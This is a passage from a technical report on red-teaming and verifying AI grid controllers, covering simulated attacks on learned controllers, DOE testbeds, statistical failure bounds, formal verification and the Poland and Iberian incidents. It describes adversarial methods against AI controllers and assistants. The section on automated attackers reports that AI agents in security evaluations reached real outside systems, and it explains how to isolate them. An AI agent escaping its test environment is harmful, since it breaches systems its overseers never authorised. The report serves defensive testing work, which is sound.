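| Full correction (*k* = 1), no delay | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full correction, readings one second late | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Half correction (*k* = 0.5), readings one second late | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

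The full correction is ideal when there is no delay, but with a one-second delay it makes the voltage swing indefinitely, while the half correction lets it settle. A policy trained in a simulator with instant messages would probably learn the full correction, since nothing in its training penalises it. An attacker who can only delay messages could then do harm, and a test limited to false readings would miss this attack.

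Co-simulation still simplifies the communication side. In *SCEPTRE*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, Sahakian, Abate and colleagues (2025) argue that simulators such as NS3 capture a network's general behaviour but lack the detail to study specific vulnerabilities or targeted attacks. Sandia's SCEPTRE uses emulation instead. Virtual machines run the same control-room software a utility would use, and virtual field devices exchange data with a simulation of the grid. A single mid-sized server is enough for most models.

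Testing is slow because the virtual devices run in real time. The grid simulation has to keep pace with them, and Sahakian and colleagues find it difficult to connect one that runs slower. A test of 1,000 half-hour attacks takes 500 hours, about three weeks. By comparison, Siemens's simulator in the SPADES project ran about 1,000 random attacks in an hour on its 32-core machine.

SCEPTRE's virtual devices are also generic. They perform the functions of a real relay or inverter without reproducing any manufacturer's software, so they won't contain a flaw specific to one version of a product. When that version matters, testers can wire the real device into the emulation.

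Sandia has started to apply this approach to AI with STAISYS, a newly funded project that will put AI into emulated energy systems, attack it and measure the uncertainty in the results statistically, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* (August 2026). The project has published goals but no findings yet. The money comes from AI-FORTS, a programme that also covers defending the grid against AI-enabled attacks, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*.

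### Real devices in a simulated grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test with real power, the simulator calculates the voltage at the point where an inverter would connect. An amplifier produces that voltage, the real inverter responds, and sensors measure its current and send the readings back to the simulator. Testers learn how quickly the inverter reacts, whether it carries out commands in full, and whether its built-in protection overrides the controller.

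Hardware-in-the-loop tests show how real equipment behaves, but only for the devices in the laboratory. Everything else is still a model, and the amplifier and sensors add a delay that can create a swing a real grid wouldn't have. The term "hardware-in-the-loop" also covers weaker arrangements, such as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's SPADES experiment, in which the batteries supplied data but took no commands.

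The largest facilities test equipment at the scale of a wind turbine or a data centre. Wallen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Data Center Power Systems*, describe two grid simulators at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), rated at 20 and 7 megavolt-amperes, which supply real equipment with a voltage that testers can deliberately disturb. Their examples concern the equipment that powers data centres, for instance whether it stays connected through a brief voltage dip. They do not cover AI controllers.

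The real-time limit matters more for slower controllers. Shereen and colleagues trained their attacker on a microgrid for 20,000 runs of 1.2 seconds. The same training on hardware would take about two and a half days, allowing 10 seconds to reset between runs, but few laboratories would want to disturb an inverter 20,000 times. A dispatch controller acts only every five minutes, so an attacker that learns against it has to train in a simulator.

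Even a short hardware session can produce a less flattering result than simulation, as it did for Haider and colleagues' shuffled sensor streams.

### Idaho's test grid and the TAIGR programme

A full-scale test grid replaces the simulated network with real lines. The one at Idaho National Laboratory can run at up to 138 kV, a voltage many US utilities use for regional transmission. According to *Test bed to bolster grid resiliency and security* (Himmelstein, 2022), it has up to 32 miles of reconfigurable distribution line and 16 miles of transmission line, with its own command centre.

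On such a grid, protection equipment trips real breakers, and a controller's mistake has physical consequences whether or not anyone modelled them. But a few dozen miles of line can't reproduce a cascade across a region, because they have too few parallel paths for the power to take. A test grid also can't show how thousands of customers would respond. Sahakian and colleagues add that physical testbeds are costly to run, take a long time to configure and may be damaged during an attack. A red team would therefore look for attacks elsewhere and bring only a short list to a test grid.

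In 2025 the laboratory launched TAIGR (Testing for AI Grid Resilience), which is intended to use this grid to test AI-enhanced control systems. Huffman (2025) reports in *TAIGR* that utilities, vendors, regulators and academics met for a two-day workshop, where vendors admitted they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI products. The workshop led to AMARANTH, a project on AI safety and resilience funded by the Department of Energy. TAIGR follows the model of CyTRICS, a government programme that examines industrial control equipment for vulnerabilities.

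As of August 2025, TAIGR's working groups had not yet developed their test procedures. Participation is voluntary, which helps attract vendors but also lets those with the weakest products stay away. A list of products that passed would be useful to a utility, but it couldn't learn much from the average result about products that never took part.

The closest published work from Idaho is the white paper by Stewart and colleagues, funded by the office that also funds AMARANTH. It ranks uses of AI by how much harm ten kinds of attack could do, using criteria such as the size and length of an outage, the risk to life and the cost. In their published example, predictive maintenance ranks lowest, fault location moderate to high, and autonomous grid control highest. They rank grid control highest partly because false frequency data could make the controller split the grid unnecessarily.

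The ranking rests on expert judgement rather than test results, and Stewart and colleagues stress that the same use could rank differently at another utility. It is still a sensible way to allocate scarce time on real equipment. A maintenance forecaster may never need testing there, but a controller that can open breakers on its own should not go into service without it.

### Sandia's voltage controller, from laboratory to Lubbock

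Sandia has tested an AI controller at most of these levels. Sandia Lab News' *As data-center demand grows* describes software that forecasts demand and available power, then coordinates inverters, batteries and other devices to keep the voltage within limits.

The team began in simulation, then connected the controller to commercial inverters and battery hardware in a laboratory, where a real-time simulator provided fast-changing grid conditions. Rachid Darbali-Zamora, one of the engineers, says that simulations don't really capture communication problems, so the laboratory tests also checked whether the controller still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed.

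The team then tested the controller at two field sites in Lubbock, Texas: a Sandia wind facility and a microgrid at Texas Tech University that includes a data centre. They ran the controller for an entire day and compared the voltage with that on a day without it. Voltage at the site is typically about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Darbali-Zamora said "you can visually see that the voltage in the system is improved".

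The improvement is plausible, but one day with the controller and one without is a very small sample. If the second day was cloudier or the data centre was busier, the voltage would have differed anyway. Switching the controller on and off on alternate days for a month would separate its effect from the weather. The test also compared the AI only with no coordinated control, so it doesn't show that the AI did better than a fixed rule would have.

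Sandia Lab News describes no adversarial test at any stage, but Charlie Hanley, a senior manager, says that the system helps to defeat attacks on energy infrastructure. The late messages come closest to being evidence for this. An attacker can cause the same delays but would time them to do the most harm, perhaps just after a large load has switched off, whereas ordinary delays occur at random. A hardware test in which a learned attacker controls only the timing of the delays would be a modest extension of what the team has already built.

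The field site would also be the wrong place to begin, because an operator can't let a red team push real customers' voltage outside its limits. Any attack in a field trial has to be mild, and a conventional controller has to stand by. Field trials are better for finding problems that nobody thought to include in the laboratory setup, such as a mislabelled sensor or a device that doesn't respond to commands on hot afternoons.

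### Mjölnir: adversarial tests on uploaded models

Few utilities have the staff to build any of this. In April 2026, the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, a shared testbed for AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model and choose which adversarial tests to run. The results estimate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak sensitive data, and how well it performs when something around it fails. Users can then see which models are more robust and by how much.

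Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues, in *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability*, had already built an online testbed of this kind for attacks on load forecasts. Mjölnir extends the idea to many kinds of energy model, which could give a small utility evidence that it now has to get from the vendor.

The comparison needs care because Pan and colleagues' and Shereen and colleagues' results depended heavily on which controller the attacker had trained against. A fair comparison would test every model against the same attackers, at several attack budgets, and against an attacker trained on that model. The Department of Energy has not said which attacks Mjölnir uses or how it sets their limits.

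The department has also not said whether users can upload the safety checks along with the model. If they cannot, Mjölnir tests only the model, the narrowest of the scopes described earlier, and a utility that chose the more robust model might still end up with the less safe system.

### Stormbreaker: tests for language-model assistants

Stormbreaker, which the same two organisations released in July 2026, extends Mjölnir to language models and agents that use them to carry out tasks. Such agents are becoming more capable. *Argonne's GridMind* (Argonne National Laboratory) describes AI agents that can coordinate several kinds of grid analysis, from reliability checks to scheduling. PNNL (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services in July to evaluate AI tools that help grid operators respond to emergencies.

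An assistant's performance depends on more than its language model. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) also lists system instructions, user prompts, guidance on particular skills, available tools and the environment the assistant works in. An ordinary benchmark changes only the model, while Stormbreaker's configuration transfer method also varies one or more of the other parts in a controlled experiment.

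Take an invented assistant that reads alarms after a fault and tells the dispatcher which line tripped first. It normally uses a tool that looks up the present connections of the grid. The operator wants to install a newer language model and tests both versions on 100 past faults, with and without the tool:

| Correct answers out of 100 | With the lookup tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 92 | 80 |
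| New model | 95 | 55 |

The new model looks slightly better when the tool works, although a lead of three cases could easily be chance. When the tool fails, the new model is much worse. The old model gets 12 fewer answers right without the tool, so an operator who assumed the same drop for the new model would expect 83 correct answers, but it gets only 55. The operator would find this problem only by testing both changes together. The effect of the guardrails in Lee and colleagues' nuclear control room depended on the model in much the same way.

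The number of combinations grows quickly. With six parts and two options for each, there are 2⁶ = 64 configurations. Testing each one on 100 faults takes 6,400 runs, which is feasible for text, but not if a dispatcher has to read every answer.

Stormbreaker's other method, limit discovery, makes a scenario harder until the model fails. For the same assistant, testers might increase the number of alarms that arrive within ten minutes and repeat each level 20 times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question:

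| Alarms in ten minutes | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 19 |
| 300 | 18 |
| 600 | 9 |

If the operator requires 90% accuracy, the limit appears to be between 300 and 600 alarms, and the next test should use about 450. But 18 correct answers out of 20 at 300 alarms are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 70%, so the testers also need many more runs at 300 before they rely on that result.

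The limit applies only to the kind of difficulty they increased, which was the number of alarms. An assistant that copes with 300 true alarms might fail with 20 if one of them is false. An adversarial version would keep the total number of alarms fixed and increase how many are false, much like testing a controller at budgets of 2%, 5% and 10%. The most informative version would also include a dispatcher, because a wrong answer that any dispatcher would reject matters less than one that sounds right. PNNL already has a suitable place for this, which it describes as a control-room simulator of the kind utilities use, shared by researchers and industry.

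### What the programmes have published so far

As of early October 2026, the Department of Energy has announced what Mjölnir and Stormbreaker can do, but doesn't appear to have released results from testing any controller or assistant on them. The same is true of TAIGR and AMARANTH, and of the MAGIC project, whose red-teaming will use a facility at NLR that combines emulation with connections to real devices. Of the American programmes covered here, only SPADES, which ended in 2023, has a published red-team finding against a learned grid controller.

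This may reflect how new the programmes are. Vendors might agree to a test only if the results stay private, and a detailed report on a weakness could help an attacker. But utilities can't use results they never see, so the laboratories could publish the attack models, the budgets and anonymous failure rates without naming a product or describing the attack that broke it.

Europe has published more results, though almost all come from simulation. Tjhay and colleagues' attacks, the 2026 AI4REALNET challenge and the microgrid experiments at KTH all ran without power equipment. There doesn't yet seem to be a public service in Europe or Asia that tests uploaded grid controllers as Mjölnir promises to.

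### Choosing which attacks to replay on hardware

Because hardware allows few runs, testers usually search for harmful attacks in a simulator and replay only those on the hardware. This checks whether the simulated failures also occur on real equipment, but it can't find failures that the simulator missed.

Suppose a red team runs 100,000 attacks in a simulator and 400 of them cause harm. The team sorts the 400 into 20 groups of similar attacks and replays one from each group on real equipment, along with 40 attacks picked at random from the 99,600 that were harmless in the simulator. If two of those 40 cause harm, then roughly 5% of the 99,600, or about 5,000 attacks, may be harmful too. With only 40 replays, this estimate is very uncertain. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 600 to 17,000, but even 600 would mean that the simulator missed more harmful attacks than it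 found.

A team that used all 60 hardware runs on known failures would have missed this. The two unexpected cases also help improve the simulator. If both involved a slow inverter, for example, the team can add the delay to the model and search again.

Testers can also check how much a result depends on their assumptions. Sandia National Laboratories' *DRE* adds this analysis to emulation, along with surrogate models, which are fast approximations of a slower test. A surrogate fitted to a few hundred emulated attacks could screen thousands of others. However, it is least reliable for attacks unlike those it was fitted to, and these are the ones a red team wants to find. The team should confirm any result from the surrogate in the emulation.

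### Keeping an automated attacker inside the test

Expert red teams are slow and expensive because people must write each attack sequence by hand. As an alternative, PNNL is developing an automated attacker that learns multi-step attacks on both the software and the physical process. It trains offline against a detailed emulator, and experts can guide what it learns. NLR's Cyber-GOAT project has a similar aim. NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a tool for autonomous red-teaming of industrial control systems.

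In 2026, AI agents in security evaluations reached real outside systems, and Stanciuc (2026) writes that companies were breached in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Testers who use an automated attacker therefore have to remove every route out of the test environment instead of relying on instructions that tell the attacker to stay inside.

How much isolation a test needs depends on what the attacker can do. Pan and colleagues' learned attacker could only pick a line from a list in a simulator, and none of those choices gave it access to the internet. An agent that writes and runs its own programs isn't limited to a list, so it needs a separate network with a barrier that its own software can't reconfigure. It also needs someone outside the test who watches for attempts to cross that barrier and can cut the power.

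Real equipment makes isolation harder. A commercial inverter or battery may have its own connection to the manufacturer, possibly over a mobile network that bypasses the laboratory's firewall. Testers need to find and disable such connections before the attacker starts. Many language-model agents, however, need a connection because they run on a supplier's servers. It is better to run the model locally. If that isn't possible, the link should carry only the model's text and never give the agent general internet access.

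Networks inside the testbed must also be isolated from each other for the results to be valid. SCEPTRE sends data between the simulated grid and the virtual devices over a separate management network, which stands in for the physical wiring of sensors and switches. An attacker that reached this network could change the simulated physics directly, and the test would record a blackout that a real intruder could not reproduce. Testers should log traffic on the management network and discard any run in which the attacker touched it.

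## What a test result shows about physical attack surfaces, and what it cannot show

If a red team makes a controller black out a simulated grid, the test proves that the controller can't always keep that grid running. A run without a blackout proves much less, because the testers may have missed an attack that would have worked.

### What a failure establishes

The record of a failure includes the conditions that caused it: the demand, the grid layout, the attacker's changes and the version of the controller. Anyone with the same setup can repeat the failure, which makes it the firmest evidence that red-teaming produces. But the fault may lie in any part of the system under test, including the simulator, as it did for one of the failures in NREL's study.

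A controller's failure in a test doesn't show how likely an attack is. Testers assume the attacker already has the access specified in the attack model, so the test doesn't measure how hard that access would be to get.

Tests are also good at ranking the parts of a grid that a controller depends on most. Tjhay and colleagues ranked the readings most likely to change a decision, and Pan and colleagues' attackers probably learned which lines matter to several controllers. A ranking can be useful even if the simulator gets the size of the damage wrong. If the simulator overstates every overload by a fifth, the worst lines will still rank near the top.

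However, a ranking covers only what the attacker could target. Pan and colleagues' attacker could cut about 10 of 59 lines, so the rest have no rank, and their absence from the ranking doesn't show that they are safe. The order can also change with the attacker, so the lines, readings and devices that rank near the top under several attackers deserve protection first.

### What a clean record establishes

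Suppose a controller would fail in a share *p* of all the runs it could face. The chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 26%, ten clean runs in a row still happen about 5% of the time. A higher failure rate would make them rarer than that, so 26% is the 95% upper bound after ten clean runs. In general:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, none with a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
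|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

Pan and colleagues used 10 test scenarios and Tjhay and colleagues used 35 episodes, too few for even a perfect result to rule out a substantial failure rate. Pan and colleagues' hardened controller completed all 10 of its three-day runs when nobody attacked, but that record is compatible with a failure rate of 26% per run, or about 30 blackouts a year. Even 1,000 three-day runs without a blackout would not rule out one roughly every three years.

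The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and simulated runs often aren't. A team might take 10 weeks of weather and demand data and run each week 20 times with different random faults. If failures depend mainly on the weather, the team has closer to 10 independent runs than 200, and the bound is nearer 26% than 1.5%. Testers should report how many separate weeks or seasons their runs came from, as well as the total number of runs.

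### An attacker who picks the moment

Even a correct bound applies only when conditions are like those in the test and occur as often. An attacker has no reason to keep to those frequencies. The PARL controller completed all 10 runs in which it was not attacked, but lasted an average of seven steps against an attacker that had learned which line to cut.

A little probability shows how quickly the bound loses its value. Let *A* be some condition that the attacker can wait for, such as a cold evening with one line out for repairs. Then:

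failure rate when *A* holds ≤ upper bound / probability of *A*

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If a condition *A* occurs in 1% of runs, the controller could still fail up to 30% of the time when *A* holds. If *A* occurs in one run in 1,000, the same formula gives about 300%, so the runs don't limit the failure rate under *A*. An attacker who falsifies readings can create conditions that never arise in ordinary runs, and failure-free ordinary runs provide no bound on the failure rate under those conditions.

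Testing with an attacker present helps, but the resulting bound covers only attackers that behave like the one used in the test. For example, Shereen and colleagues' PPO controllers would have passed against one learned attacker and failed against another.

Testing every possible cut of one line avoids this problem because it leaves no one-line cut on the simulated day untested. Testers can't try every measurement value, because each measurement can take any value within a range.

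### Covering every input with formal verification

Formal verification deals with this problem by calculation. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) defines it as checking that a model's output stays in a safe range for every input in a chosen region, rather than for a finite set of test points.

The idea works on a very small scale too. Take an invented controller that reads the overload on a line, *x*, which can be anything from 0 to 20 MW. It orders a generator to reduce its output by:

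*y* = *x* − max(0, *x* − 10)

The order rises with the overload up to 10 MW and then stays there. An engineer wants proof that it never exceeds 15 MW. The awkward part is the bend in max(0, *x* − 10), so the verifier replaces that term with a straight line that never lies above it. A flat line at zero qualifies and gives *y* ≤ *x*, which allows orders of up to 20 MW. That is true but too loose to be of use. The line *x* − 10 qualifies as well and gives:

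*y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 10) = 10

This proves the limit for every overload from 0 to 20 MW, including values that no tester would have thought of.

A real neural network has hundreds of such bends, and the looseness builds up from layer to layer. The widely used tool α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the result. If that isn't enough, it splits the problem at the bends and handles each piece separately. According to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), the tool returns "true", "false" or "unknown" within a time limit. "Unknown" means it found neither a proof nor a violation, so an operator can't count it as a pass.

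The largest grid in the verification work covered here has 793 buses. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) verified neural networks that replace a standard dispatch calculation, which takes the demand at each point on the grid and finds the cheapest generator settings that respect the limits on voltages, line flows and generators. The networks are at least 40 times faster than a conventional solver, and some designs are thousands of times faster. The researchers examined how badly the networks could violate each limit under any combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values.

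The verifier only checks whether a stated limit holds, so it can't directly compute the largest possible violation. The researchers instead narrow it down by repeatedly halving the range. If the verifier proves that a violation never exceeds 8%, they test 4%. If it then finds a case that exceeds 4%, they test 6%. When the verifier runs out of time, they keep the last limit it proved, which is still valid but may be higher than the true maximum.

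For comparison, Giraud and colleagues ran each network on 5,000 sampled cases. Most of the violations were small, though some were large, and the certified upper bounds were higher than the worst violations in the samples. They take this as evidence that sampling misses the worst cases, but part of the gap could also come from loose bounds. When the verifier produces an input that breaks the limit, anyone can run that case to tell the two explanations apart.

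"Verified" in their results means that the size of every violation has a proven upper bound, which isn't always zero. They trained some networks with a penalty for the worst case that a fast verifier could not rule out. In the design that predicts generator settings, this cut the bound on violations of generator power limits by at least 55%. It also brought the bound for generator voltage down to at most 10% of nominal voltage beyond the permitted range on all four test grids, and to zero on the 118-bus grid. An operator with a permitted band of ±5% could not accept a controller based on a 10% bound.

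The network's design also affects what the guarantee covers. If the network predicts only generator settings, an ordinary power-flow solver calculates the rest. The solver balances generation and demand exactly, but the verifier can't analyze its repeated calculations, so the line flows aren't certified. If the network predicts the voltage at every bus, the verifier can check all the limits. However, these predictions don't match demand exactly, and Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the system. The line flows are therefore certified for a grid state slightly different from the real one.

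### Verification weighed against testing

Verification can bound a controller's behavior for every input in a range, which no number of test runs can do, so the bound holds even when an attacker chooses the input. If someone falsifies demand readings but keeps them between 60% and 100% of nominal, the generator settings still can't violate their limits by more than the certified amount. But those settings can still be wrong for the true demand and overload a line, because the certificate only guarantees that they are permissible for the demand the controller reads.

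Giraud and colleagues' certificates also cover only a single calculation on a grid with a fixed layout. Losing a line changes the equations, so each layout needs its own proof, and a topology controller's main job is to change the layout. Some researchers are working on guarantees that hold over time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to prove that a controlled system is stable or never enters an unsafe region, and *Toward AI Trustworthiness* looks for sets of states that an AI-controlled system never leaves once inside. Such proofs need a mathematical description of how the grid responds, and they apply to the real grid only to the extent that the description is accurate.

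Grid size is another obstacle to formal verification. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) reports that the computation required rises significantly with the size of the system, so its method proves results on small grids and checks medium-sized ones by sampling. The paper argues that this makes the guarantee for medium-sized grids almost assured, which falls short of the certainty that formal verification is meant to provide.

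Verification tools can also restrict the controller's design. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) includes a network that predicts whether an outage will cause a cascade. That network does not use the electrical properties of the lines because one verification program in the study supports only a simple type of layer. Making a model easier to verify may therefore make it represent the grid less accurately.

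Verification is hardly worth the effort for a simple limit such as "never order more than 15 MW", because a line of ordinary code after the controller can enforce it. Verification is more valuable when the harm comes from many settings in combination, as with line flows. Testing remains the only practical way to examine weeks of switching, missing data and dispatchers' behaviour. An operator who has the resources to do both should verify the hard limits, test the rest, and use any violation the verifier finds as a starting point for tests.

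### The simulated grid and the real one

Tests and proofs both apply to a model of the grid. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that much existing work on threats to the grid relies on synthetic or outdated layouts that don't reflect the resilience of real ones. They call for published test systems that obey the N-1 rule and have realistic demand, generation and reserves. They also found that studies differ in how they model basic processes, such as generators' automatic response to frequency, the use of reserves and the disconnection of customers, and that these differences often lead to conflicting results.

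Suppose an attack leaves a grid unable to supply 2% of demand. Grid2Op would end the run there, and a tester might record a blackout. A simulator that disconnects customers in stages would cut off 2% of them and continue the run. Testers could therefore report the same attack on the same controller as a blackout or a local power cut, depending on the simulator.

Differences between the simulator and the real grid can make a controller look worse or better than it is. A test grid that breaks the N-1 rule exaggerates the harm from losing one line, while a test that leaves out fast voltage swings understates harm. Because these errors affect different attacks, they don't cancel, and no single correction factor will turn a simulated failure rate into a real one.

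An operator can measure part of the gap between the simulator and the real grid by replaying a past disturbance in the simulator and comparing the result with the recorded measurements. A close match suggests that the simulator is accurate only for disturbances of that kind. Grids rarely come near collapse, so operators have little data on the conditions a red team cares about most.

### Physical surfaces that a controller test leaves out

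A line-loss test represents the effect of a physical attack. It doesn't examine how the attacker got to the line or what else broke on the way. The same is true of most physical attack surfaces, and each needs its own assessment:

| Left out of a controller test | What could go unnoticed | Assessment that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access to sites | An intruder can reach equipment and operate or damage it by hand | Site security survey, with a supervised attempt to get in |
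| Protection relays | A relay trips too early, too late or not at all | Audit of the actual settings, and tests of the relay itself |
| Dynamics faster than the simulator's step | The grid collapses between two steps | Dynamic simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests |
| Equipment damage | Repeated switching or overloading wears out a breaker or transformer | Thermal and wear studies, and condition monitoring |
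| Firmware and supply chain | A device no longer does what its documentation says | Firmware analysis, checks on signed updates and supplier audits |
| Insiders | Someone with legitimate access bypasses the outer defences | Access review and an insider-threat programme |
| Simultaneous failures | One cause disables several safeguards together | Common-cause analysis and exercises with several faults at once |

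Other rules already cover some physical attack surfaces. According to the US National Academies, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued a physical security standard a year after a 2013 attack on a substation. Meeting such a standard gives a utility evidence about its fences and locks that no controller test could supply, but no evidence about how its controller would respond if someone got past them.

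Equipment damage is easy to overlook because most simulated lines and transformers return to service undamaged. In the 2020 competition, a line that the opponent had disconnected was available again after four hours. An attack that destroys equipment could keep a line out of service for far longer, and a controller that copes with a four-hour outage may not cope with one that lasts a month. Information Trust Institute's *Securing the Grid's Edge* warns that attacks on inverters can overload transformers and lines, damaging equipment well beyond the inverters themselves. A red team could partly account for such damage by keeping a lost line out for the rest of the run and recording the total time spent above each thermal limit. An engineer who knows the equipment would still need to assess the actual damage.

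A common-cause analysis identifies what several safeguards share, such as a power supply, a maintenance contractor or a software version. If the controller and its conventional backup rely on the same measurement network, one intrusion can disable both. A test that disables one component at a time will miss this shared dependency.

### Why insiders change the odds

Red teams usually start with an attacker who already has some access. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Insider Threats Reshape Cybersecurity Risks in Power Grids* describes a study by researchers at Michigan Technological University and the University of Michigan-Dearborn of how attackers might get that access. Their model represents an attack as moves between system states, such as from a compromised office account to a compromised control system. It estimates how much time the system would spend in each state in the long run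 and weighs the consequences.

The researchers found that insiders, and outsiders they help, can reach high-impact states in fewer steps, each more likely to succeed. In an invented example, an outsider who has to pass five barriers, with a 40% chance at each, succeeds about 1% of the time, while an insider who faces two barriers, with a 70% chance at each, succeeds 49% of the time. Insiders also leave fewer traces, so an operator who sees little suspicious activity can't conclude that the risk is low.

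The study compared several defences in simulation. Zero-trust segmentation, which divides the network into zones and checks every connection between them, did best overall. It improved the combined risk score by 7.6% over the baseline and reduced the modelled exposure to cyber compromise by 68.55%. Dedicated workstations for privileged users reduced a different exposure, the modelled link between cyber and physical systems, by 45.58%. No single measure substantially reduced all the main risks, and the best choice depended on the assumed mix of outsider, insider and supply-chain attacks.

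These figures come from a model and depend on its assumed probabilities, so the decimal places mean little. But the contrast between 68.55% and 7.6% shows that a defence can remove two-thirds of one exposure and still hardly change the total, because the rest of the risk lies elsewhere. Hardening a controller against false measurements could likewise do little to reduce the total risk at a utility where an employee can alter the commands directly.

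*Risk 7 Malicious Insider Threat*, from MRO, a regional reliability organisation in North America, notes that few controls detect an insider who is still preparing an attack. Computer logs typically record suspicious events only after the attack has begun. MRO also reports that 65% of insider incidents across all industries in 2024 were unintentional mistakes and 31% were malicious. Testers who include insiders should therefore include a well-meaning engineer who loads the wrong grid model. This case is easy to simulate and apparently more common than sabotage.

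### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers damaged control equipment at wind and solar farms in Poland and also attacked heat and power plants. CERT Polska, a national computer emergency response team, investigated. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes intrusions into ordinary industrial equipment, not a failure of AI.

An attack in Poland cut contact between at least 30 wind and solar farms and the companies that run the local distribution networks. The attackers corrupted the firmware of devices the operators used for remote control, and in two cases they disabled protection relays. The farms kept generating, and the attack did not affect the stability of the Polish grid. According to analyses that CERT Polska cites, losing the output of all the farms would not have affected the grid's stability either under the conditions at the time. At a large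 heat and power plant, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data.

An attack on a second, smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people, came to light later. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers shut down the plant's steam turbine and water treatment. Staff restored operation quickly, and customers kept their heat and electricity. The plant first blamed a contractor's mistake because maintenance was under way at the time. The investigation took more than three months and found that the attackers had reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the distribution company managed.

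A controller test could have prepared an operator for one part of this, the sudden loss of contact with many sites that are still running. Suppose a region's wind farms are producing 200 MW when their data links fail. A controller that treats missing values as zero would order 200 MW from other plants, and the region would have a surplus because the wind farms are still supplying power. A controller that uses the last known values would do better at first but get worse as the wind changed. Testers can replace the readings with zeros, frozen values or clearly marked gaps, first for one site and then for many. Tjhay and colleagues' random faults affected one reading at a time, so a good score in their test is little evidence of how a controller would handle this case.

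No controller test would have found the rest. Firmware analysis would show whether a device accepts corrupted firmware. A controller that receives only power flow and voltage measurements would not detect the disabled relays, because those measurements look normal until something goes wrong. The route through the mobile network depended on a configuration that let any device on the network contact any other. CERT Polska found that this configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It recommends that operators include such networks in penetration tests and red-team exercises, and treat them like the internet if they can't check their security themselves.

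Operators who mistake a real attack for a contractor's error may also explain away strange behaviour by a controller. A full-loop exercise could test for this by staging an attack during planned maintenance and measuring how long the staff take to suspect an attack.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The official account of the blackout of 28 April 2025 does not attribute it to an attacker or list an AI controller among its causes. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

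Significant voltage variations began at 10:30. Operators later followed an agreed procedure to damp oscillations on the grid, which also raised the voltage, although it stayed within the permitted range. At 12:32:57 a group of generators disconnected. They stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators tripped. At 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first group disconnected, Spain's remaining alternating-current connections to France and Morocco opened. In a simulator with five-minute steps, the whole collapse would take up less than a tenth of one step.

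Several factors combined, and a controller test could have exposed only some of them:

| Factor in the blackout | Could a controller test have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage | Yes, with a model that includes voltage and represents these plants correctly |
| Operators had to switch shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage, by hand | Yes, if the simulator includes the delay |
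| Some conventional generators followed their reactive-power targets less closely than required | Only if testers deliberately model plants that break the rules |
| Protection settings at many generators diverged from requirements or didn't suit the system's needs | No, unless someone first collects the actual settings |
| Small generators, such as household solar panels, disconnected | Only if the model includes them and their protection |
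| The Iberian grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe within seconds | No, unless the test uses a dynamic simulator |

If a solar plant has a fixed ratio of reactive to real power and absorbs 20 Mvar while producing 100 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar at 50 MW. A fall in output therefore pushes the voltage up even though nobody has asked for less voltage support. A controller trained on a model in which these plants respond to voltage would choose its actions as if they would absorb more reactive power when the voltage rose, but they would not.

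The shunt reactors show why a test has to follow events over time. Operators had disconnected some when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service, and staff could not connect the rest in time. A test that started from a fresh grid state at each step would not reproduce this shortage.

Many of the dispatch tests described earlier would have been misleading about the problem in Spain, because they judge danger by how heavily the lines are loaded. Low loading was part of that problem, since lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. A topology controller that acts only when a line reaches 98% of its limit might have done nothing, and an N-1 check based on DC power flow leaves out voltage. A red team could have found this gap beforehand by starting some runs with light loading and high voltage, and counting high voltage as harm.

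Spain and Portugal both have automatic defences that disconnect customers when the frequency falls. These operated as the grid collapsed, but ENTSO-E explains that they couldn't stop a blackout caused by excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which probably made the voltage harder to control. Testers who try a controller's fallback only with lost generation or overloaded lines will not find out whether it makes an overvoltage worse.

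## Turning findings into operating limits, fallback rules and retests

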